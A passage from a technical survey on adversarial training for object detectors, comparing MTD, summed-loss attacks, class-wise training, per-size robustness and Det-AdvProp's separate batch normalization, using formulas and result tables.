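Both $S_{\text{cls}}$ and $S_{\text{reg}}$ lie inside the full set of images that the budget allows. Write $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for that full set. Then

$$\max_{\bar x\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(x)} L_{\text{det}}(\bar x)\ \ge\ \max_{\bar x\,\in\,S_{\text{cls}}\cup S_{\text{reg}}} L_{\text{det}}(\bar x),$$

because searching a larger set can't give a smaller maximum. A perfect attack on the summed loss would always find an image at least as damaging, by total loss, as the best one MTD could choose. If MTD trains on stronger attacks, it can only be because real attacks are inexact.

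A single step isn't enough to create the advantage. Suppose the losses are linear over the distance ε, as FGSM assumes, and let $g = g_{\text{cls}} + g_{\text{reg}}$. A step along the summed gradient raises the total loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A step along the classification gradient changes it by $\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{cls},i})\,g_i$, which is never larger, because each term in the sum is $|g_i|$, $-|g_i|$ or zero.

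A hypothetical three-pixel example shows what the separate attacks gain. The classification gradient is (4, 1, −3) and the regression gradient is (1, −3, 2), so their sum is (5, −2, −1). The table gives the predicted rise in each loss when every pixel moves by one unit.

| The step follows | Rise in classification loss | Rise in regression loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification gradient | 8 | −4 | 4 |
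| Regression gradient | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Summed gradient | 6 | 2 | 8 |

MTD would train on the second image, which raises the total loss by 6, although the summed attack raises it by 8. The summed attack is weaker only when each loss is considered separately, raising classification loss by 6 instead of 8 and regression loss by 2 instead of 6.

MTD can find a higher total loss in one step only if the loss curves enough over the distance ε that a straight-line prediction gives the wrong image. This may well happen at ε = 8, but showing it would require comparing the total losses the three attacks reach on the same images, and Zhang and Wang report only accuracies. MTD also makes two attempts per image and keeps the better one, which would strengthen almost any attack. Their table doesn't include the summed attack with two random starts.

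Another possible explanation doesn't require the summed attack to be weak overall. Most of the tests target only or mainly one loss, but training on summed attacks exposes the detector only to compromises between the two. MTD trains it on images that strongly attack one loss. This explanation fits MTD's results, but it also implies that training on classification attacks should give the best defense against classification attacks, and the VOC table contradicts that.

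### What to expect from stronger training attacks

If MTD's advantage comes from inexact attacks, it should shrink as the number of attack steps per training update increases. With enough steps, the summed attack should reach a total loss at least as high as the separate attacks do, and plain adversarial training should perform as well as MTD. If MTD still performed better when both methods used ten-step attacks, its advantage would have to come from the kind of images it trains on. A fair test would also give both methods the same amount of computation, so the summed attack would take twenty steps for every ten that MTD spends on each loss. Zhang and Wang used one-step attacks for efficiency and did not make this comparison.

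The attacks on YOLOv4 in the previous section offer some indirect evidence. On KITTI at ε = 8, the summed attack was clearly weaker than the objectness attack with one step but almost as strong with ten, as expected if extra steps correct a poor first direction. On the COCO traffic subset, the gap never exceeded one point at any budget, with one step or ten, so there was little to correct. However, these gaps are in mAP, which is only loosely related to the total loss.

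### Adding the objectness loss in YOLO

Choi and Tian extended MTD to YOLOv4's objectness loss and made the same kind of t-SNE map for a KITTI driving scene. This time the images from classification attacks and those from regression attacks did not overlap, while the objectness attacks lay between them and overlapped both. They concluded that MTD tends to neglect either classification or regression because it always chooses between them, and that an objectness attack is more likely to hurt all three tasks at once. The map is weak evidence, since it covers one image and t-SNE can distort distances. Choi and Tian acknowledge that separate groups don't rule out an image that attacks both losses.

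The method makes three attacked images, each with a one-step attack on a different loss, and keeps the one with the highest total loss. It then trains the detector on both that image and the clean one. Training uses ε = 4, and testing uses ten PGD steps at the same budget.

| Training images | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, summed attack | COCO subset, objectness attack | COCO subset, summed attack |
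|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 28.4 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Regression attacks | 37.9 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Classification attacks | 39.3 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.4 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 39.7 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| MTD | 36.1 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Worst of all three | 42.3 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 33.6 |

Here summed-loss training beats MTD in all four columns, the opposite of the VOC result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MTD, which never directly attacks objectness, the weak point of this detector. Choosing the worst of the three separate attacks is a better test of attacking losses separately, because it uses every loss, as the summed attack does. It beats summed-loss training by 2.6 and 1.2 points on KITTI, but by only about 0.2 on the COCO subset.

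The KITTI results also count against the idea that training on stronger attacks gives more robustness. For any given weights, the total loss on the worst of the three images is at least as high as on the objectness image. Yet training on objectness attacks alone gave about 7 points more than training on the worst of the three. MTD likewise picks the worse of two images, and on KITTI it did worse than training on either kind of attack alone.

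Choi and Tian hypothesize that the gradients of the two losses conflict more on KITTI than on COCO, so that improving robustness to one kind of attack on KITTI hurts robustness to the other. It's also possible that total loss is a bad way to choose training images, because a higher loss need not mean a lower average precision.

The advantage of objectness training may be narrower than it appears in the table. Choi and Tian tested the trained detectors only against objectness and summed attacks, which do most of their damage through objectness. They also report no clean mAP for these detectors, so any loss of accuracy on unaltered images is unknown.

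### Whether extra tasks protect a network

For the trainer, gradients that partly cancel are a nuisance, but they also get in the attacker's way. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that networks are fragile partly because they learn too few tasks. They studied networks in which several tasks share a backbone and the total loss is the average of the task losses. For small changes, the most an attacker can raise this loss is proportional to the length of its gradient. If there are $M$ tasks with independent gradients of similar size, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. For two tasks whose gradients have correlation $\rho$, their formula gives

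$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Two unrelated tasks bring the vulnerability down to 71% of a single task's, but at a correlation of 0.8 it is still 95%.

The reduction depends on averaging the losses, but a detector usually adds them. If the two gradients are unrelated and equal in size, an attacker can raise the sum 1.41 times as much as they could raise either loss alone. Each loss then rises only 71% as much as it would if attacked separately, which is the same compromise as in the three-pixel example. The theory therefore does not predict any protection against an attack on the classification loss alone.

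Mao and colleagues found that training a network on a second task often improved its performance on the main task under attack, even when the attacker targeted only the main task. They trained 110 networks on pairs drawn from 11 tasks on indoor scenes, such as segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection, and attacked the main task with 50 PGD steps at ε = 4. The second task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10% on average relative to a network with one task. They also ran adversarial training on street scenes, using images that attacked both tasks. Compared with single-task adversarial training, this raised the segmentation score under attack by 2.4 points and improved depth estimation by 8.4%.

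Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on 935 combinations of the same 11 tasks. It held for attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change. Extra tasks did not reliably help when the limit applied to each pixel, which is the usual rule for detectors. Among networks with the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the multi-task versions were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

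According to Ghamizi and colleagues, the number of tasks matters less than how fragile each one is. They derived an upper bound on how much vulnerability a new task adds. The bound depends on that task's gradient and on the most vulnerable task already present. In the four task combinations they plotted, most of the increase in vulnerability came when the attack began to include segmentation. For YOLOv4, this would mean that the objectness output largely determines how fragile the detector is, which agrees with the results of Choi and Tian's attacks.

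Tuning the task weights made a depth network more robust to PGD but not to stronger attacks. The network had segmentation as its second task, and PGD raised its error by 5.7 times its clean value with equal weights but only 1.3 times with tuned weights. Under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, the rise was 17.2 times with equal weights and 18.3 times with tuned weights. Ghamizi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second attack, which they designed to rebalance the task gradients at each step. Reweighting a detector's losses to make it robust is likely to have the same problem, so it is worth testing against an attack that chooses its own weights.

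### Balancing the gradients instead of separating them

A trainer could also keep both losses in the attack and correct the conflict between their gradients. For classifiers, *GAT* (2023) combines adversarial training with extra tasks and looks for Pareto-optimal trade-offs, where no loss can be reduced without increasing another. It reached 56.21% robust accuracy on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10. For detectors, recent work on conflicting gradients is mainly about creating attacks.

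The clearest measurement comes from robotics. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch attack on robot-control models that produce an action through a series of denoising steps. The attacker wants to disrupt several steps at once, and adding up their losses works worse as the number of steps grows. A method called PCGrad repairs part of the damage. When two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ point against each other, so that $g_1\cdot g_2 < 0$, it removes the opposing part before adding them:

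$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2.$$

With three target steps, PCGrad raised the attack's success rate from 92% to 100%, and with five from 77% to 100%. With ten, it raised the rate only from 14.9% to 30.9%. Summing can therefore weaken an attack considerably even in a multi-step optimisation, so it isn't safe to assume that more steps would make MTD unnecessary. But a detector has two or three losses, and in *DRIFT* summing weakened the attack only slightly with three.

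*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) applies a similar correction to attacks on detectors. It makes the gradients from different viewpoints orthogonal so that a painted pattern works from many angles. It addresses conflict between views of an object and keeps the classification and regression losses combined.

Separating the losses can also weaken an attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which a patch attacked only the IoU between predicted and true boxes. The patch lowered the IoU to around 0.6 but left the confidence high, so the detector still found the object and the attack failed even on a single image. The paper therefore combines IoU and confidence in one loss.

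Even the classification loss alone can contain a conflict. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which aims to remove hidden triggers planted during training, examines detectors that score each class independently. The gradient of their classification loss combines the push against the correct class with pushes on all the other classes, so following it is generally not the most direct way to make the detector miss an object or give it a chosen wrong label. MTD's separate classification attack would have the same problem.

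If PCGrad were used to generate attacks on a detector, it would change the summed gradient only on images where the two losses oppose each other overall. Zhang and Wang found that attacking either task also harms the other, which suggests that such images may be in the minority. PCGrad would also not correct a difference in size between gradients that agree in direction, so the trainer would have to rescale them in a separate step.

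## Unequal robustness across classes and object sizes

Robust mAP averages over classes, so it can hide very large differences between them. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) trained an SSD with a method meant to spread the attack evenly over the classes in each image. Under attack on PASCAL VOC, the detector scored 19.9% mAP, but its average precision was 43.5% for cars and 3.3% for cows. All the objects in an image share one perturbation, so they compete for it much as the classification and box-regression losses do.

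### Three kinds of imbalance

A detector's training data can be uneven in how many objects each class has across the dataset, how many each class has within a single image, and how large the objects are. These imbalances are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

Class frequencies in a single image can differ from those in the whole dataset. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019), a review, gives an example from COCO, where people are far more common than parking meters overall but can be outnumbered by them in a particular image. A class's frequency in the dataset also doesn't determine how well a detector finds it. The review cites a study in which a class with the fewest examples was among the best detected. Detectors also struggle with small objects even though COCO contains many of them, so a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation.

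The method of Chen and colleagues, class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), corrects only for class counts within one image.

### Object-wise and class-wise attacks

Chen and colleagues start from an object-wise attack. Let $\ell^{\,i}_{\text{cls}}$ and $\ell^{\,i}_{\text{reg}}$ be the classification and regression losses of matched default box $i$, and let $N$ be the number of matched boxes in the image. The attack looks for one perturbation, within the budget, that maximises

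$$L_{\text{obj}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\min\{\ell^{\,i}_{\text{cls}},\beta\}+\min\{\ell^{\,i}_{\text{reg}},\beta\}\Big].$$

The cap $\beta$, set to 6, stops a single object from dominating the sum. A classification loss of 6 means the detector gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25%. Beyond that point the capped loss is flat, so its gradient is zero and the attack increases the loss on the other objects instead. DAG achieves something similar by dropping proposals that the detector already misclassifies.

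The class-wise attack keeps the cap and changes the weights. If the image contains $C$ classes, and class $c$ has $n_c$ matched boxes, it maximises

$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\Big[\min\{\ell^{\,i}_{\text{cls}},\beta\}+\min\{\ell^{\,i}_{\text{reg}},\beta\}\Big].$$

Suppose an image contains nine people and one dog, each with one matched box and the same loss $\ell$. Averaging over objects gives a loss of $\frac{1}{10}(9\ell+\ell)$, of which the dog contributes a tenth. Averaging by class gives $\frac{1}{2}\big(\frac{9\ell}{9}+\ell\big)$, so the dog contributes half and each person an eighteenth.

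These weights affect the attack only at pixels where the loss gradients of different objects have opposite signs. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the dog's loss by 4 and lowers each person's by 1. The sum over objects is 4 − 9 = −5, so the object-wise attack lowers the pixel, which helps the detector find the dog. With class weights, the dog contributes 4 and the people together contribute −1, so the attack raises the pixel. If a pixel influences only the dog, both attacks move it by the same amount in the same direction, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient.

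The shares in this example are equal because each object has one matched box. In SSD's illustration of a cat and a dog, two default boxes match the cat and one matches the dog, so the object-wise loss counts the cat twice. Class weights remove this difference between classes but not within a class. A person who matches five boxes still outweighs one who matches a single box, and a very small person may have only the one match that SSD guarantees every object. *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* confirms that the attack covers every matched box, not just the best one for each object.

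Classifiers have a related problem. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that a single perturbation applied to many images harms some classes more than others, and used a separate perturbation for each class. This is harder in a detector, where the predictions for a dog and the person beside it depend on many of the same pixels. CWAT keeps one perturbation and changes how much each class contributes to it.

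### Overall results on VOC and COCO

Chen and colleagues trained SSD with a VGG-16 backbone and attacked it with ten PGD steps at ε = 8. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and for MTD they used their own faster re-implementation.

| Training | VOC clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, regression attack | COCO clean | COCO, classification attack | COCO, regression attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
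| Clean images | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Summed loss, no cap | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | – | – | – |
| MTD | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

Class weights don't help on VOC, where CWAT scores half a point below object-wise training in every column. On COCO, CWAT scores higher in every column, by 4.2 points under the classification attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes per image, which is usually small in VOC. The formula supports this explanation, because if an image contains only one class, the class-wise loss is the object-wise loss divided by a constant, and the two attacks are identical.

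The cap seems to matter more than the weights on VOC. The object-wise loss is the ordinary summed loss with a cap on each box, and it beats the uncapped version by 5.6 points under the classification attack. But these results may be noisy. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues capped each task's total loss instead of each box's. Clean mAP was 43.0% with a cap of 6, 34.3% with a cap of 8, and 46.9% with no cap. A higher cap should behave more like no cap, so something besides the cap probably influenced the scores. Differences of half a point therefore mean little. Li and colleagues later found no significant advantage for CWAT over plain adversarial training under a stronger attack.

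### Whether the weakest classes gained

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that they improve robustness "effectively and evenly" for all classes. Every VOC class gained over the undefended SSD under the class-wise attack, but by amounts ranging from 3 points for cows to 35 for aeroplanes.

Comparing CWAT with object-wise training is a better test of the class weights, since both use the cap. The next table is calculated from Chen and colleagues' per-class scores. The middle columns give the average of each detector's five lowest class scores, and the last two give its lowest score, which is for cows in every case.

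| Attack | mAP, object-wise | mAP, CWAT | Five lowest, object-wise | Five lowest, CWAT | Cow, object-wise | Cow, CWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD's attack | 22.5 | 22.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Object-wise attack | 22.9 | 22.4 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Class-wise attack | 20.3 | 19.9 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Under the first two attacks, CWAT works roughly as intended, with the mean falling slightly while the weakest classes gain more than a point. Dogs improve by 2 to 4 points under all three attacks. In exchange, stronger classes become less robust, and trains lose about 6 points under MTD's attack and the object-wise attack.

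CWAT helps the weakest classes against some attacks but not against the class-wise attack, which is the strongest of the three and the one CWAT trains against. Under that attack, the five lowest scores fall slightly and cows lose almost half of their already low score. Cars score 13 times as high as cows after CWAT, compared with 7 times after object-wise training.

Chen and colleagues give no clean scores by class for their trained detectors, so we can't tell from the figures whether cows are unusually easy to attack or just hard for these detectors to find. Supporting the claim of more even robustness than earlier methods would require scores by class for MTD, which they don't give. They also give none for COCO, where class weights raised the mean most.

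A class-weighted attack shifts damage between classes, much as in the example of the nine people and the dog. Against the detector trained on object-wise attacks, switching from the object-wise to the class-wise attack lowers the score for dining tables from 31.7% to 22.0% and for horses from 37.3% to 27.7%. The score for people falls by only 0.6 points, cars barely change, and chairs rise from 9.5% to 10.9%. The reason may be that a dining table often stands among several chairs, and a horse among several people, so class weights would direct more of the attack at the table and the horse. This is an inference, since nobody has broken the scores down by the number of objects in the image.

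It may also explain an exception that Chen and colleagues noticed. The undefended SSD scores 9.2% on cars under the class-wise attack but 1.0% under the object-wise attack. Cars tend to appear in groups, and each car in a group gets less weight. Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the class-wise attack fails on classes that usually appear as large objects.

### What weights within an image cannot correct

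Suppose only 10 of 1,000 training images contain a dog. Class weights can give the dog half of the attack in each of those 10 images, but the other 990 contain no dogs, so the detector still sees very few attacked dogs. To correct this, the trainer would have to show the 10 images more often, add new images of dogs, or increase the weight of dogs across the whole dataset.

CWAT also leaves the weight update unbalanced. In Chen and colleagues' published algorithm, the class-wise loss determines only the perturbation. The weight update then uses the ordinary detection loss on the attacked image, where the dog beside nine people still contributes about a tenth of the loss on objects. CWAT may therefore make the dog very hard to find but train the detector only weakly to find it.

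The weights also don't depend on how fragile a class is. Two classes with one object each get equal weight, even if one is already much easier to attack. Evidence from classifiers suggests that such differences are common. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that adversarial training often widens the differences in error between classes. A classifier's training image has only one label, so competition between classes within an image can't be the only cause.

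For classifiers, researchers have tried remedies that act on the whole dataset. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures robustness by class in trained models, surveys several of them, including methods that adapt the attack strength to each class and methods that directly optimise the worst class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adds class weights to the inner maximisation. It searches for the distribution over classes that gives the highest expected loss, then trains the classifier against that distribution. A class with high loss gets more weight even if it never shares an image with another class. The same weighting could be used in detectors alongside CWAT, because the two methods correct different imbalances.

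### Few recent results by class

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 report the per-class robustness of adversarially trained detectors. *LipSSD*, which combines MTD with architectural constraints, bases its main comparisons on mean scores, even on KITTI, which has only three classes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark of existing models, summarises the results of its PGD attacks on COCO detectors as mAP.

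*AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, provides limited evidence that robustness learned on one class may not carry over to another. It tested two adversarially trained detectors against attacks on stop signs. The one trained on attacks against people did noticeably worse than the one trained on attacks against stop signs. But the paper attributes the gap to mismatches in both class and patch type, so the result does not isolate the effect of class.

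### Small, medium and large objects

The evidence on size is better because COCO's standard scores include separate APs for small objects (area below 32 × 32 pixels), medium objects and large objects (above 96 × 96). Li and colleagues reported these scores for Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a version of DETR that trains faster), all with ResNet-50 backbones, after plain adversarial training. They attacked each detector with 20 PGD steps at ε = 4. The percentages in brackets are the share of the clean score that remains.

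| Detector | Object size | Clean AP | Classification attack | Regression attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 15.0 | 5.6 (37%) | 9.7 (65%) |
| | Medium | 32.4 | 14.9 (46%) | 21.3 (66%) |
| | Large | 40.7 | 22.2 (55%) | 27.7 (68%) |
| FCOS | Small | 16.4 | 6.4 (39%) | 14.0 (85%) |
| | Medium | 33.2 | 16.0 (48%) | 29.9 (90%) |
| | Large | 40.8 | 22.4 (55%) | 36.4 (89%) |
| DN-DETR | Small | 12.5 | 5.3 (42%) | 8.2 (66%) |
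| | Medium | 34.1 | 17.7 (52%) | 25.7 (75%) |
| | Large | 49.6 | 26.7 (54%) | 41.9 (84%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness at each size depends on its clean accuracy at that size. Under the classification attack, this holds for rank order without exception. Every detector does best on large objects and worst on small ones, both before and after the attack. At any one size, the detectors also rank in the same order before and after. DN-DETR, for example, is the weakest of the three on small objects and the strongest on large ones in both cases.

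But differences in clean accuracy explain only part of the gap between small and large objects. Faster R-CNN keeps 49% of its overall AP under the classification attack. If every size kept that share, small objects would score 7.4 instead of 5.6, and large ones 20.1 instead of 22.2. The other two detectors also keep a smaller share of their AP on small objects than on large ones. Large objects lose the most points (18.5, against 9.4 for small ones in Faster R-CNN), but only because their clean AP is so much higher.

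The regression attack hardly produces this imbalance in Faster R-CNN, which keeps 65% to 68% at every object size. Faster R-CNN's offsets are relative to box size, so the same error in an offset lowers the IoU equally for small and large boxes, whereas a shift of a few pixels would ruin a small box and barely affect a large one. The regression attack does hurt small objects more in DN-DETR, which predicts from a single-scale feature map. Li and colleagues think the single scale is also why DN-DETR does so much better on large objects in clean images.

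Faster R-CNN is therefore more fragile on small objects mainly in detecting and classifying them. Li and colleagues suggest that the detector parts designed for small objects, such as feature maps at several scales, stop working properly under attack. Small objects may also be more fragile because the attacker can use their surroundings. In a detector whose predictions depend on a window 228 pixels wide, an object 20 pixels wide fills less than 1% of the window, and one 200 pixels wide fills 77%. Almost all the altered pixels that influence the small object's score lie outside it. An attack restricted to the pixels inside each box would test this explanation.

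Class weights don't remove the difference between sizes. When Li and colleagues ran the class-wise attack on the same Faster R-CNN, the detector scored 6.2, 15.7 and 22.4 for small, medium and large objects, close to its scores under the classification attack. Size also depends partly on class, because some classes, such as sports balls, are usually small in photographs. Differences between classes could therefore explain part of the gap between sizes, and separating the two effects would require robust AP for each class at each size.

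## Separating clean images from attacked images inside the network

The classification and box-regression losses favor different changes to the pixels of an attacked image. A second conflict arises during weight updates, because a detector has to work on both clean and attacked images, and an update that lowers the loss on one kind may raise it on the other. MTD and CWAT change how attacked images are generated but do not address this second conflict. Det-AdvProp and RobustDet address it by using some separate parameters for each kind of image.

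### How learning one kind of image affects the other

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, which introduced RobustDet, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) tried to measure the conflict. They took an SSD already trained with MTD, trained it a little further on one batch of images, and recorded how the loss changed on another batch. Training on clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most attacked ones. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and this increase was the larger of the two.

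They also compared the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, layer by layer. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ are the gradients from the two kinds of image, their measure of "entanglement" is

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2}.$$

PCGrad uses the same ratio to decide how much of one gradient to remove. When $R$ is negative, a small step that lowers the loss on attacked images raises it on clean ones. Dong and colleagues found some negative values in the first few layers and high values elsewhere. They consider high values a problem too, because they expect a well-trained network to have already learned what the two kinds of image share, so the remaining gradients should be unrelated. But when $R$ is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on one kind of image also lowers it on the other, so only the negative values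 are evidence of conflict.

The loss changes are better evidence, though one of them may have another explanation. A detector at the end of adversarial training is probably near a minimum of its loss on attacked images, so almost any step away from that minimum, including a training step on clean images, would raise that loss. This doesn't explain the larger effect in the opposite direction.

### Batch normalization and the auxiliary set

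Det-AdvProp separates the two kinds of image in the batch-normalization layers. Such a layer takes each feature $z$ and computes

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. These are the normalization statistics. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are ordinary weights that the network learns. During training the layer also keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and it uses these at test time, when there may be only one image.

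Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Before its scale and shift, batch normalization then centres clean images at −0.71 and attacked images at 0.71, whereas each kind would be centred at 0 if normalized alone. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) attributed the weak robustness of classifiers trained on both kinds of image to this mixing. The paper treats clean and attacked images as two different domains and proposes a separate batch normalization for each.

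Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same idea for a different goal, improving a classifier's accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, adds attacked images to the training data and passes them through an auxiliary set of batch-normalization layers. Clean and attacked images share all other weights. On ImageNet, the standard large classification dataset, AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points.

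### Det-AdvProp step by step

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, adapted AdvProp to detectors. They wanted the augmentation to act while the detector itself trains, because the benefits of augmenting the backbone's pre-training had largely disappeared after fine-tuning. For each image, Det-AdvProp does the following:

1. It makes an attacked version with one-step attacks and MTD's selection rule, running the image through the auxiliary set to compute the gradients.
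2. It computes the detection loss on the clean image with the main set, and on the attacked image with the auxiliary set.
3. It updates the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

MTD lowers the loss on the attacked image only, so Det-AdvProp differs from it both in adding clean images and in splitting the normalization.

After training, a detector that will see only clean images no longer needs the auxiliary set. Chen, Xie and colleagues discard it and use the main set for every image. The finished detector has the same number of parameters and the same speed as an ordinary one, and anything it learned from attacked images must be in the shared weights.

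Chen, Xie and colleagues also used a much smaller perturbation budget than the earlier experiments. Their default was ε = 1, and they used values from 1 to 3 when comparing attack strengths, whereas MTD and CWAT used 8. For their smaller detectors, they chose targeted attacks with random wrong labels because untargeted attacks, which are stronger, slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

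The tests used EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, in sizes D0 to D5. Besides COCO, they used COCO-C, a copy of the COCO validation images with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The table gives COCO AP for the medium-sized D3. All the rows except the first use at least one auxiliary set.

| Training | COCO | COCO-C | Share of clean score kept |
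|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8 | 28.8 | 61.5% |
| Regression attack | 47.1 | 30.0 | 63.7% |
| Classification attack | 47.2 | 30.5 | 64.6% |
| Attack on the summed loss | 47.1 | 30.4 | 64.5% |
| Both attacks, three normalization sets | 46.7 | 30.6 | 65.5% |
| Det-AdvProp | 47.6 | 30.8 | 64.7% |

Det-AdvProp has the highest score in the first two columns. Its training takes about three times the usual computation, but this doesn't account for the gain. An ordinary D3 trained for three times as many epochs reached only 47.0 on COCO and did not improve on COCO-C.

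Chen, Xie and colleagues infer from the summed-loss version's lower scores that the two losses' gradients cancel. But the difference is small. Attacking the summed loss gives 1.6 of the 2.0 points that D3 gains on COCO-C, and 2.6 of the 2.7 points that D4 gains. On clean images, choosing between the two attacks adds 0.5 points for D3 and 0.2 for D4 and D5. Any attack at this budget seems to provide most of the benefit.

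The version with three sets has one for clean images and one for each attack. It retains the largest share of its clean score but loses the gain on clean images. The paper attributes this loss to excessive regularization, meaning the attacked images constrain the network so much that it underfits the clean ones. This version also trains on two attacked images for every clean one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the third set or the extra attacked images caused the loss.

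Other results fit the view that Det-AdvProp acts as data augmentation. Its gains are larger when the detector has less to learn from. Without a pre-trained backbone, D3 improves by 2.1 points instead of 0.8. In single-class detectors, the gain is 3.3 points for donuts, which appear in 1,585 training images, and 0.3 for people, who appear in 66,808. The improvement on COCO-C is greatest for random noise, which, like an adversarial attack, changes each pixel slightly. Det-AdvProp also helped when Chen, Xie and colleagues tested their COCO detectors on PASCAL VOC 2012 without retraining, improving all six sizes by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

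Later comparisons were less favourable. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) found the benefit "subtle" on small detectors. Its own method attacks the summed loss and leaves batch normalization unchanged. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) added mildly corrupted images to the training data of every PASCAL VOC detector, and Det-AdvProp then failed to improve clean AP consistently over the pre-trained detector. If ordinary corruptions give much of the same benefit, adversarial images may take more computation than is needed to get it.

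### No test against attacks

The paper tests robustness mainly with corruption and domain shift, neither of which involves an attacker. An appendix compares Det-AdvProp with MTD-style adversarial training, also at ε = 1. The adversarially trained D3 scored 45.3 on clean images (COCO) and 29.9 on corrupted ones (COCO-C), against 47.6 and 30.8 for Det-AdvProp. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the clean score by 1.5 points and raised the corrupted score by 1.1. The appendix reports no scores under FGSM, PGD or any other attack, so these results don't show which method is more robust to attacks.

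Evidence from classifiers suggests that a Det-AdvProp detector would have little robustness to attacks. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on equal parts clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10, then tested them with ten PGD steps and with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, both at ε = 8. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

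| Normalization in training | Set used at test time | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | Shared | 88.1 | 49.8 | 7.0 |
| Two complete sets | Clean | 94.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Two complete sets | Attacked | 82.8 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Separate scales and shifts only | Attacked | 81.9 | 51.0 | 44.6 |
| Separate statistics only | Attacked | 85.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |

A network with two complete sets of normalization parameters can be accurate on clean images or robust to attacks, depending on which set it uses, even though all its other weights are the same. AdvProp and Det-AdvProp always use the clean set, which has almost no robustness in this experiment. Using the attacked set instead would lower clean accuracy by about 12 points. The trade-off therefore remains after splitting the normalization, but the user can choose between clean accuracy and robustness after training.

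### Whether the statistics really differ

Det-AdvProp and RobustDet are both based on the assumption that clean and attacked images have different enough statistics for a network to treat them separately. Det-AdvProp needs this difference only during training, when the trainer knows which images are attacked, but RobustDet must also recognise attacked images after deployment, when no one labels them as attacked.

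Zhang and colleagues dispute the assumption that clean and attacked images form two domains. The original evidence was a plot comparing the statistics stored in the clean set with those in the attacked set. But each set had its own scales and shifts, which alter the features passed to later layers and so change the statistics measured there. When Zhang and colleagues fed both kinds of image through the same scales and shifts, the statistics almost coincided. The remaining gap was about as large as the gap between clean images and images with random noise of the same magnitude. Yet random noise at ε = 16 lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to zero.

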